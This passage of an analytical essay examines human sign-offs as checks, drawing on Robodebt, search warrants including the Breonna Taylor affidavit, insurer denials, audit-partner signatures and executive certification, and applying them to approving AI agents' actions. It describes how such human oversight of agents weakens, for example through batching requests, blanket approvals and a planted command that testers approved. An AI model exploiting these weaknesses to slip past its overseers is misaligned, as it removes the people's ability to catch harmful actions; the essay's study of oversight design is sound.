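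Staff had previously asked people for payslips and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for records of their fortnightly earnings. The rules let staff spread a year's income evenly over the period only when they had tried everything else. The new system did so whenever people didn't supply the figures themselves. Averaging can give wrong results because benefits depend on income in each fortnight. A casual worker who earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 would appear to have earned $1,000 in all 26. Centrelink could then conclude that it had overpaid the worker in the fortnights when they earned nothing.

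Robodebt therefore removed real review as well as human labour, so the wrong debts do not show what happens when a purely formal sign-off is removed. The case is more useful for showing how the same fault causes more errors when a system handles more cases.

An interim phase helps to separate the effect of less checking from that of automation. From July 2015, before the software was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand. With less checking to do, they handled 100,000 discrepancies in about a year, roughly five times as many as before. For 2016–17, with automation, the department expected to handle about 783,000, nearly eight times the interim figure. These ratios are rough, because the last figure was a forecast and staff numbers may have changed. But they suggest that people still limit volume even when they check very little, though the limit is much higher.

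The old limit left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined. Some of those must have been real overpayments, since about four in five manual investigations ended in a debt. But the limit also had an advantage, because staff who could not pursue everyone had to decide which cases were worth pursuing.

### How long a fault runs

The number of people a fault reaches is roughly

people affected = cases per week × weeks until someone stops it

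Suppose every case contains the fault and involves a different person. At 20,000 cases a year, a fault that someone stops after 26 weeks affects about 10,000 people. At 20,000 cases a week, it affects 520,000 in the same time. To limit the number to 10,000 at the higher rate, someone would have to stop the fault within three and a half days.

For Robodebt itself, 520,000 in 26 weeks is too high because it counts letters rather than people or wrong debts. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, a chapter by a Senate committee, reports that at least 200,000 people were affected between November 2016 and March 2017. At 20,000 letters a week, Centrelink would have sent well over 300,000 in that time.

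The formula also treats the time to discovery as fixed, but people may notice a fault sooner if it affects more of them. If no one investigates until there are a thousand complaints, a slow system will harm about as many people as a fast one before the investigation, but over a longer time. A limit on volume helps most when discovery takes a set time regardless of scale, as with an annual audit or a court case.

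People noticed the problems with Robodebt early. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by December 2016, and the Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, up from 835 the previous July. Yet the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses earlier ministers of ignoring repeated warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. Those ministers belonged to the rival party, but the dates alone show that the scheme continued for years after its problems were known.

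According to the minister in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the scheme eventually raised $1.76 billion in alleged debts unlawfully against some 526,000 people. At the old rate, investigating that many cases would have taken staff about 26 years. A slow process would have protected most of these people even if the government had been just as stubborn.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The proposed measures include a clear route for people to seek review, published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body to audit the systems. These measures could shorten how long a fault lasts, but they would not restore the old limit on how many cases the government can process in a week.

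### When the signer is fast and the asker is faster

Slowing every request also delays the urgent and harmless ones. Someone who needs a gun for protection this week has to wait like everybody else, and an engineer may need approval to fix a server that is already failing. An emergency exemption like the one in the FBI's rules for searches helps, but it gives impatient people a reason to call their requests emergencies.

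People who need approval can also ask for it less often. FBI staff ran searches in batches, and many developers tell their coding tools not to ask again. Ohm and Frankle expect people to look for loopholes in any deliberate delay, and they think IEX may have chosen a physical cable partly because nobody can remove it through software. A human checkpoint is easier to get around, because people can combine many requests into one and the approver, who also saves time, has little reason to object.

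Even without such tricks, a signer who doesn't read adds very little delay. The table shows how many sign-offs one person could give in an hour of continuous work, and how many people would be needed to approve every action of an AI agent that takes 3,000 an hour.

| Time per sign-off | Sign-offs per hour | Signers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, the median for Utah warrants | 20 | 150 |
| 8 seconds, about the average in Yan's experiment | 450 | 7 |
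| 1 second, a quick click | 3,600 | 1 |

Shorter reviews cause less delay and limit volume less. Some delay remains even when the reviewer approves every request without reading it, because people are often away. An agent that needs approval at two in the morning may have to wait until breakfast, which gives somebody a chance to notice a problem. The prospect of that wait also gives the user a strong reason to approve everything before going to bed.

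Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents already produce actions and information faster than users can meaningfully review them. Among other changes, they want developers to add friction at strategic points. If one action in 500 spends money, deletes data or publishes something, an agent that takes 3,000 actions an hour needs only six sign-offs in that time, and the rest can run at full speed. One person can manage that. Even if they approve requests without reading them, the agent can't make a thousand payments while they are away, because each payment needs a sign-off.

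Limiting the rate of sign-offs limits the damage only if each one covers something small, such as one payment below a fixed amount or one message to one recipient. A single approved script can delete ten thousand files. If the signer approves scripts or whole plans without reading them, a limit of six sign-offs an hour may allow as much harm as requiring no sign-off at all.

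## The written record a sign-off leaves

Even when a signer approves a request without reading it, the request usually stays on file, and an investigator can read it if the resulting search or payment goes wrong. The file is worth more than what the people involved say afterward because the requester wrote it before knowing how things would turn out.

### Before the outcome is known

William Stuntz, an American scholar of criminal law, made this argument about search warrants in *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991). Police who search without a warrant explain themselves only afterwards, usually at a hearing on whether a court should admit what they found. Hindsight sways the judge, as Bar-Gill and Friedman noted, and it also lets the officer tell a story that fits both the law and whatever the search turned up. An officer who searched a man on a hunch and found a gun can later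 claim to have seen a bulge in his jacket, and often nobody can contradict this. An officer who applies for a warrant has to give the reason before searching and can't replace it with a better one later.

None of this requires a careful magistrate. The date and the oath do the work, so this benefit could survive even an automatic signer.

Suppose an officer invents tips from informants to justify 100 searches, and ten of the searches happen to turn up drugs. If officers explain themselves only at hearings, the courts will hear about only those ten, because the other ninety produced no evidence to argue over. In all ten, the tip will seem to have been right. If the officer had to apply for a warrant before each search, there would be 100 sworn tips on file, and ninety of them would have led to searches that found nothing. Honest officers also get bad tips, but not at that rate. Someone would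 still have to collect and count the applications to notice the pattern, and a court that hears one case at a time has no reason to do so.

### Questioning a sworn statement

A statement made in advance is of little use if nobody may challenge it, as was the case in Delaware until 1978. Detectives investigating a sexual assault swore in a warrant affidavit that they had personally spoken to two people at the youth centre where the suspect, Jerome Franks, worked, and that both described him wearing clothes like the attacker's. Franks's lawyer wanted to call two witnesses from the centre to testify that they had never spoken to those detectives, and that anything they told another officer was "somewhat different". The trial judge refused, and Delaware's Supreme Court agreed, holding that a defendant could never dispute the truth of such an affidavit.

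In *Franks v. Delaware*, the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Harry Blackmun, for the majority, reasoned that the requirement of probable cause would mean nothing if an officer could lie to a magistrate and be confident that the lie would hold. The procedure he set out works like this:

1. The defendant identifies particular statements in the affidavit and offers evidence that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. Carelessness isn't enough.
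2. The court ignores those statements and asks whether the rest would still justify the search. If so, the challenge fails.
3. If not, the court holds a hearing, at which the defendant must show that the officer probably did lie or act recklessly.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the warrant is void and the court excludes whatever the police found.

At the second step, the court asks whether an honest application would have been good enough, regardless of whether this particular magistrate would have refused it. An officer therefore can't defend a lie by pointing out that the magistrate signs everything.

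Delaware objected that magistrates would take less care if their decisions were no longer final. Blackmun replied that courts already reviewed warrants for sufficiency without undermining magistrates, and that the real weakness was the one-sided hearing. A magistrate hears only from the police, often in a hurry, and has no access to facts that might contradict them. This limits diligent signers as well as lazy ones, because careful reading can reveal a weak argument but rarely a false fact.

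The rule is narrow. It does not cover lies told by an informant rather than the officer, and its remedy is to exclude evidence, which does not help a person whose home contained none.

### The warrant for Breonna Taylor's home

On 12 March 2020, detectives in Louisville, Kentucky, obtained warrants to search five addresses in a drug investigation. Four were in the city's West End. The fifth, about ten miles away, was the home of Breonna Taylor, who was 26. Officers broke down her door shortly after midnight. Her boyfriend thought they were intruders and fired once. The officers fired back 32 times, killing her. They found no drugs or money.

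Detective Joshua Jaynes had sworn the affidavits, and his sergeant, Kyle Meany, had approved them. Judge Mary Shaw then signed the five warrants within twelve minutes, according to Louisville Public Media (2022). She averaged less than two and a half minutes per warrant, only a little quicker than the Utah median. Shaw could have read the papers beforehand, but a careful reader would have had grounds to object. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that the affidavit contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which the police had to show to enter without knocking.

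The false statements were harder to spot. Jaynes swore that a US postal inspector had verified that the main suspect, a man who had once dated Taylor, was receiving packages at her home. Shaw could not have known from the page that this was untrue. But because Jaynes cited an official source, others could check the claim. In May 2020 Tony Gooden, a postal inspector in Louisville, told the local television station WDRB that the city's police had never consulted his office. A different agency had asked about the address in January, and the office had found no suspicious packages.

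The officers' explanation of the affidavit changed, though the affidavit itself stayed the same. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2022) sets out what Jaynes and his partner, Kelly Goodlett, later told investigators. "J.M." is a fellow officer.

| Date | Statement | Source given for the packages |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2020 | Jaynes's sworn affidavit | A postal inspector had verified them |
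| 1 May 2020 | Letter from Jaynes and Goodlett to investigators | J.M., who had contacted the postal service |
| 19 May 2020 | Jaynes to Louisville police investigators | J.M. "nonchalantly" mentioned Amazon or mail packages |
| 12 August 2020 | Goodlett to state investigators | J.M. said "in passing" that he had verified them |
| 14 June 2022 | Jaynes to the FBI | J.M. made a "nonchalant comment" about mail or Amazon packages |

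Over two years, Jaynes's account had changed from an official verification to a colleague's casual remark. A casual remark is very hard to disprove, so investigators would have had much less to work with if he had offered only that version. According to prosecutors, J.M. had in fact told Jaynes in January 2020 that he knew of no such packages.

Jaynes never stood trial, so these remain allegations against him, but Goodlett pleaded guilty to conspiracy in August 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Louisville, Kentucky, Police Detective Pleads Guilty to a Federal Crime*, she admitted that she knew the affidavit was false and out of date, and that she and another detective had met in his garage at night to agree on a cover story. Louisville Public Media (2022) reported a further allegation from the court papers, that another officer had withheld information that Taylor's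 boyfriend might be in the apartment and armed. A written application makes it possible to check later for omissions like this, as well as for false statements.

### What became of the charges

Prosecutors charged Jaynes and Meany in August 2022 with violating Taylor's right to be free from unreasonable searches. The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. Prosecutors also charged two felony versions, one because the case involved a dangerous weapon and the other because Taylor died, which can carry a life sentence. They also accused Jaynes of conspiracy and of falsifying the letter of 1 May, and Meany of lying to the FBI about who had wanted permission to enter without knocking.

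Judge Charles Simpson threw out both felony versions in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. He held that the officers at the door had used their guns to defend themselves, not to carry out the search, and that the boyfriend's shot was the legal cause of Taylor's death. Prosecutors tried again that October with a new indictment. WDRB reported that it accused Jaynes of swearing he had seen the suspect make "frequent trips" to Taylor's home when he and Meany had seen the suspect there once, months before the raid.

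In August 2025 Simpson again dismissed the most serious charges. He said he was "seriously troubled" by the officers' alleged conduct, but reasoned that one can foresee that a search without probable cause will invade someone's privacy, not that it will kill them. The misdemeanour and the charges about later lies remained, and Jaynes faced up to 25 years in prison and Meany up to five.

The prosecution had begun under President Biden. In March 2026, the Justice Department under President Trump asked Simpson to dismiss the remaining charges "in the interest of justice", according to AP's *Feds move to dismiss charges against officers accused of falsifying warrant* (2026). He did so a week later in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order Dismissing Case* (2026). The dismissal is with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again.

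That left Goodlett's guilty plea. The court planned to sentence her on 29 July, according to LPM News' *Judge dismissed charges against officers accused of falsifying warrant in Breonna Taylor* (2026). A jury had also convicted a fourth officer, Brett Hankison, but for his use of force during the raid, not for anything related to the warrant.

The affidavit did not protect Taylor, and it produced one admission of guilt and no trial. It did give investigators a sworn claim to compare with what Gooden, J.M. and Goodlett knew. It also made lying about the claim risky in itself. Every felony charge that survived Simpson's rulings concerned something Jaynes or Meany allegedly wrote or said after the raid to defend the affidavit. The record could not settle whether the false warrant had legally caused the death, and the most serious charges failed on that question.

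### When the record exposes the signer

Records can also expose an approver who barely reviews cases. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had signed off about 300,000 denials of patients' claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Some doctors may have spent longer than the average and read some files properly, but the average limits how many. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper review takes two minutes, the doctors could have completed at most 3,000 in that time, or 1% of the total. Without the timings, Cigna could have pointed to a doctor's approval on every denial.

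Patients used the timings in lawsuits against the company, which disputed the reporting. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of one of these suits and let the rest continue.

A long review time proves much less than a short one, because a doctor who leaves a file open for three minutes may not have been reading it. If signers learn that someone is checking review times, more of them will leave files open without reading them.

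A signer takes a greater risk by recording a specific act than by clicking "approve". In an indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) accused a man of writing in an official log that he had observed a person at particular times and that the person was "10-4", meaning safe, when he knew neither was true. It charged the false entries as a crime in themselves. A similar charge would be hard to bring over a bare click, because the signer hasn't claimed to have looked at anything.

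### Reasons that could turn out to be false

The same goes for what the person requesting approval writes. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, examined warrants from Monroe County, Mississippi, that let police enter homes without knocking. In one, the only justification for entering this way was a sentence requesting it "due to officer safety and the protection of further evidence". Much the same sentence had appeared in the county's warrants for years. It contains no facts about the house or the people in it, so nobody can catch an officer lying in it. Jaynes's claim about the postal inspector was worse behaviour, but it left a much better record because it could be checked.

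For AI systems, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who approve high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words. They also recommend recording, for every action, the evidence the system used, how uncertain it was at the time, and which rule authorised the action. Their perspective article does not test whether such records help, but the recommendation fits the FBI's experience, where ready-made reasons from a menu did little to stop improper searches.

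The second half of their proposal matters because an AI agent, unlike a detective, can't commit perjury. Jaynes's lawyer, James Dilbeck, defended the warrant by arguing that a judge who issues one need not vouch for the information in it (WEKU, 2020). That is tolerable for warrants because the officer has vouched for the information under oath. When an AI agent makes the request and the human who approves it doesn't vouch for the facts, nobody does, and an investigator needs the underlying evidence to learn anything.

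### What a log of approvals leaves out

A logged approval often shows very little. If a developer approves the "python3 setup.py" prompt and the script deletes a company's files, the log will show that a named user approved it at 2:14 in the afternoon, but it will give almost no evidence of whether the user could have known what would happen. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organisation can keep human review in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. A log of their approvals would look just like a log of real reviews, and a manager looking for somebody to blame might treat it as one.

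The objection holds for most approval logs, but it is mainly a reason to record more. If the log also keeps what the signer saw on the screen, how long they had, and whether they could have refused, an investigator can tell whether the signer was careless or unable to prevent the harm. Sometimes the investigator will find that nobody in that position could have prevented it. The remedy is then to change the prompt, because replacing the signer would achieve nothing.

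A sign-off can leave even basic details unclear, such as who gave it. Sam Aguiar, a lawyer for Breonna Taylor's family, told Louisville Public Media (2020) that he couldn't at first work out which judge had approved the raid because the signature was illegible. He suggested that judges print their names.

### Keeping it intact, and getting it read

A record made in advance loses its value if the person seeking approval can rewrite it afterwards. The simplest protection is to give a copy to someone else. Jaynes and Goodlett could write a new letter in May, but they could not revise the affidavit a judge had already signed.

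Software can make tampering visible by chaining the entries together. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character does. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters entry 40 must recompute every fingerprint from 40 onwards. A person who controls the whole log can do that, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint for comparison. Chaining does not prevent or detect entries that were false when written, but it preserves them, which is what an investigator would want.

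Finally, someone has to read the record and have the power to act on it. Taylor's death prompted a federal investigation of the Louisville police. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that it found systematic problems with search warrants that lacked probable cause. The paperwork for those warrants already existed, but it took a killing and a national outcry to bring in investigators with enough power to act on it. Power isn't sufficient either, since the department that charged Jaynes and Meany later asked the court to drop the case, although the evidence in the affidavit had not changed.

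An organisation can review its sign-off records before a disaster happens. An auditor could read one in twenty of last month's warrant applications, without the queue and urgency that the signer faced. The auditor would also know what the searches found, and could see which officers keep swearing to tips that lead to empty houses.

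## Putting a named person's signature on a decision

Investigators knew whom to question about the Louisville affidavit because Joshua Jaynes's name was on it. Any named sign-off can identify someone to question, even if the signer approved the request without opening it. Signers may also take more care when they expect to answer for a decision. Naming them makes harm less likely only if it changes their behaviour, and a name alone may not do that.

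A signer who weighs the effort of reading against the risk of blame will read a request when

*b* × *d* × *q* × *L* > *r*

Here *b* is the chance that the request is bad, *d* the chance that reading a bad request would reveal the problem, *q* the chance that investigators would trace the harm to the signer, *L* the cost of blame to the signer, and *r* the cost of reading. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, reading reveals half of the bad ones, investigators trace half of the harm, and blame costs the signer $20,000. Reading a request is then worth $5 to the signer, which is less than the cost of ten minutes of a professional's time. If something about a request suggests a one in a hundred chance that it is bad, reading it is worth $50.

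Naming a person who signs automatically is therefore likely to make them reachable, but they will look closely only at requests that seem suspicious. Being named gives them no reason to read a random sample of requests unless somebody audits the sign-offs.

### When having to answer improves a decision

Psychologists have studied accountability at length. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, summarised 266 experiments. The best-known statement of when it helps comes from Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

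- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate answer
- cares more about how they decided than about a particular outcome
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger ran an experiment to test a theory of why. According to the theory, people conform when they know what their audience thinks and become defensive when they have already taken a position, which would explain both reactions that Bar-Gill and Friedman noted. People who do not know the audience's views and have not taken a position would instead try to anticipate objections.

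A signer without time or information can meet some of the conditions. An organisation can tell them in advance that they will have to answer for the decision, and a court or regulator may be a well-informed audience that is entitled to ask. But many signers also answer to a manager who they know wants the work to go through. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found a similar conflict. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise whatever their own constituency would accept rather than the most accurate information.

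Signers who have approved the same team's requests for months also have a record to defend. If an investigator questions one approval, the signers may argue that it was sound instead of checking the next request more carefully.

The larger difficulty is that accountability works by making people think harder about the information they have. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, it reduces bias only if people know before they start that they will be held accountable, and only if the bias comes from failing to use all the relevant information. A developer who sees only "python3 setup.py" isn't neglecting any information, and being accountable won't show them what is in the script.

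Even when people have the information, the effect is unreliable. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, asking people to answer for their reasoning or for the result made no significant difference to their moral judgements.

### Auditors who had to give their names

Audits are a better test than experiments, which last an hour and have little at stake, because several countries have made the engagement partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, give their name. Researchers can compare companies' accounts before and after the change. They can't observe audit quality directly, so they use proxies such as the size of a company's abnormal accruals. These are accounting adjustments that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain and that managers can use to make profits look better.

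Britain made partners sign the audit report in their own names. Carcello and Li studied the first year under that rule in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013). Abnormal accruals fell, companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, and auditors more often issued qualified reports, in which they state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. A comparison with similar companies in the United States and Europe generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved. Liu found in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) that analysts also had better information about British companies after the rule, partly because audits had improved.

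This is hard to interpret because other parts of the same Companies Act were coming into force around the same time, and the 2008 financial crisis gave every auditor a reason to be cautious. The Netherlands also introduced a signature rule, and Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality (*Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, 2014). Their tests were sensitive enough to suggest that any effect was too small to matter economically.

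In 2009 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), floated a rule requiring partners to sign their own names, on the theory that "the act of signing itself" makes people feel more accountable. Accounting firms replied that partners already had their reputations to protect, and that fear of lawsuits would push them into unnecessary work. The PCAOB eventually settled for having the firm report the partner's name on a separate form, which it may file up to 35 days later. American partners still sign only the firm's name.

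Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this rule by comparing changes in two groups:

effect = (change at companies under the new rule) − (change at comparison companies)

The study used two main comparison groups: companies that had already announced their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors signed just before the rule took effect at the end of January 2017. The rule had no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% relative to the companies that had already announced their partner, but did not rise significantly relative to the other group.

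Chan Li worked on both this study and the British one, so the different results are unlikely to reflect different prejudices. The choice of comparison matters more. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, compared the first year of the American rule with the year before and found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. Cunningham and colleagues also saw several measures of quality rise when they made the same before-and-after comparison. But the comparison companies changed in much the same way, so the rule was probably not the cause. Their results can exclude only effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation, so the rule may still have had a modest benefit.

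Evidence from Canada helps test whether a name on a separate form is too remote to affect anyone, because different groups of auditors there had to identify themselves by a permit number in the report, by name on the American form, or by name in the report itself. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, tested eight measures of quality for each format, and again over a longer period for the permit number. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all favourable, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold.

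The British result therefore seems to be an exception. Defenders of named accountability can answer that audit partners were already highly accountable to their firms and regulators, so signing their names could add little. A bored official who has never been held accountable for a decision might respond more strongly to having to sign. But an audit partner has months and a staff to act on any extra worry, while the official may have only ten seconds to press a button.

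The evidence that signing makes people honest is weaker. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues reported in 2012 that people who signed a form at the top, before filling it in, told the truth more often than people who signed at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage reports from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, failed to reproduce the effect in a larger experiment. Outside researchers then showed that the insurance data was fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021, so it gives no support for any checkpoint design.

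### Executives and senior managers

The PCAOB modelled its signature proposal on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.

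The effect of these signatures is hard to measure. The act applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, and it also created the PCAOB and tightened the rules on internal controls. Researchers have no similar group of companies that had to follow the other reforms but not the signature requirement.

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said he hadn't known about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. When a penalty depends on what the signer knew, the signer can benefit from not finding out. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this by also making executives certify that they have set up controls to bring them important information. Many executives responded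 by asking the managers below them to sign their own certifications, which may improve the information or just spread the blame.

After the financial crisis, Britain tried another approach, the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in that area, a regulator can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager didn't sign the particular decision or know about it.

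Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined him £81,620. It found that he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to check them.

It is less certain whether the regime prevents failures. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms and managers surveyed said behaviour had improved, but they were answering their own regulator's questions about its rules. Firms have also complained about the paperwork. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to halve the burden, with the first rule changes planned for 2026, while keeping the principle that senior managers answer for their areas.

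### Blaming the nearest person

A senior banker has staff, a budget and the authority to delay a project. Many signers have none of these, and naming them may only decide in advance who takes the blame. Crootof and colleagues explain that Elish's moral crumple zone differs from a mere liability sponge because the blame protects somebody else, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. The blame shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent an accident. According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly hold the human operator, not these more distant decision-makers, liable for accidents involving robots.

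The signer is easy to blame partly because the role is so simple. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a route planner to illustrate different levels of human involvement. The planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. They find that the more a person takes part, the easier it is to explain the result but the harder it is to assign responsibility for it. A signer who can only accept or reject a request has the least influence on it, yet investigators can identify the signer in seconds.

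Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures of human oversight into five groups: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface, or the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. A rule that always blames the signer treats all five kinds of failure as faults in the person.

This is unfair, and it may also make the next accident more likely. An organisation that can close an inquiry by dismissing a signer has less reason to fix the screen that hid the problem or the quota that left no time to look. A crumple zone can cancel some of the benefit of the written record, since the evidence of a bad design is on file but nobody who could change it has to answer for it.

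The objection doesn't apply to rushed signers who could have looked but chose not to. Anthropic's testers had no quota that forced them to approve the planted command, and having to sign their names might have made some of them more careful.

### Approval as a shield

Approval can also protect the person who asked for it. In 1981 an informant told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs from a house, and described a sale there five months earlier. Officers watched the house and several others for about a month and saw people with drug records come and go, sometimes with small bags. An officer named Rombach put all this in an affidavit, and a judge issued a warrant.

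In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the lower courts held that the evidence was too weak to justify a search. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use what the police had found, because the officers had reasonably relied on a judge's approval. Dripps (1986) objected in *Living With Leon* that, unless the magistrate makes an obvious mistake, this makes probable cause "whatever a magistrate says it is".

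*Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012) extended similar protection to lawsuits for damages. Police in Los Angeles were looking for a man who had fired a sawn-off shotgun at his girlfriend. They obtained a warrant to search his former foster mother's home for any gun and anything connected with gangs. The foster mother sued, but the Supreme Court held that the officers were immune, partly because a prosecutor, a magistrate and the officers' superiors had all approved the application.

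The judge who signs a bad warrant is also immune from damages. A weak but honest application can therefore lead to an unlawful search for which nobody pays damages, because the officer relied on the judge and no one can sue the judge. This is almost the opposite of a crumple zone, since the signature removes blame instead of concentrating it.

The protection doesn't cover officers who lie, as *Franks v. Delaware* established, or applications so poor that no reasonable officer would rely on them. *Leon* also excludes cases in which the magistrate has abandoned the judicial role and become a rubber stamp. But a defendant would have to prove that, which is hard because a signed three-minute review looks much like a competent one.

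If the signer approves everything, the protection that a signature gives could leave the public worse off than having no checkpoint. Suppose that when an officer searches on thin evidence, the chance that a court will exclude what the officer finds is 30% without a judge's approval and 5% with it. If the judge approves every request, the officer can cut that risk by 25 percentage points just by filling in a form.

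Dripps defends the result in *Leon*, though not the reasoning, by arguing that the effort of applying for a warrant probably deters speculative searches more than the risk of losing the evidence does. The Burbank case supports him, since officers planning a speculative search would probably not have spent a month watching houses first. So does the FBI's experience, in which paperwork was apparently a stronger deterrent than the fear of refusal. But the defence weakens as applications get easier to write, and it fails for software that can produce a thousand plausible justifications with almost no effort.

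### Should liability follow control?

One reply to both objections is that liability should fall on whoever controls the signer's time, information and power to refuse. If a manager withholds them, the manager should be liable instead of the signer.

Sometimes this is easy to apply. Suppose a manager requires a clerk to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. The clerk has 72 seconds per file and could properly review at most 48. Because of the quota, at least 88% of the files go through without a proper review, however conscientious the clerk is. The clerk should still answer for faults that anyone would notice in 72 seconds, and the manager should answer for the rest.

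With AI agents, more people share control. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe four groups: the provider that supplies the model, the integrator that builds tools and screens around it, the deployer that puts it to work, and the people who oversee it. If a developer approves a destructive script, the integrator may have chosen to show only its file name, and the employer may have set the deadline, so each can blame the other. Contracts could assign responsibility in advance, but the company with the most bargaining power will probably write them.

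Managers can also add checkpoints to protect themselves. A manager who must show "reasonable steps" will want evidence of them, and signatures from subordinates are easy to collect. Liability for managers then creates more empty sign-offs. Regulators can prevent this only if they check what the signer could see and do before accepting a signature as a reasonable step, as they did when they examined the basis for the supplier's assurances to TSB.

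Moving liability from a powerless signer to the manager makes blame fairer. It should also improve behaviour more, because the manager can lower the quota or redesign the screen. But judging by the audit studies, the improvement may be modest. Engagement partners control the time and information on their audits, yet publishing their names mostly made no measurable difference. Those partners were already accountable in other ways, so the effect may be larger for managers who currently answer to nobody, but there is little evidence for this.

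### Who answers at an AI company

The companies that train the most capable AI models have written policies on who may approve a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework referred to governance councils, so an outsider could not tell from it which individual would answer for a mistake.

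Such executives are much better placed than a clerk because they can demand evidence, spend weeks reviewing it and delay a launch. But they also know what many of their colleagues and investors would like to hear, which makes self-criticism less likely according to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

The laws mostly hold companies responsible, not individuals. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of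 any such developer's annual revenue. SB 53 doesn't require an executive to certify the report personally, whereas executives of companies listed on American stock exchanges must certify their companies' accounts.

New York came closer to requiring a named person. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

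The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to matching responsibility with control. Companies that sign it commit to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks to particular parts of the organisation, including senior managers, and to giving those people the staff, money and information they need. The code is voluntary, but under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a false statement in California. In both cases the company pays the fine and decides whether the executive who approved the statement faces any consequences.

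## Deterring deliberate misuse by requiring a second person

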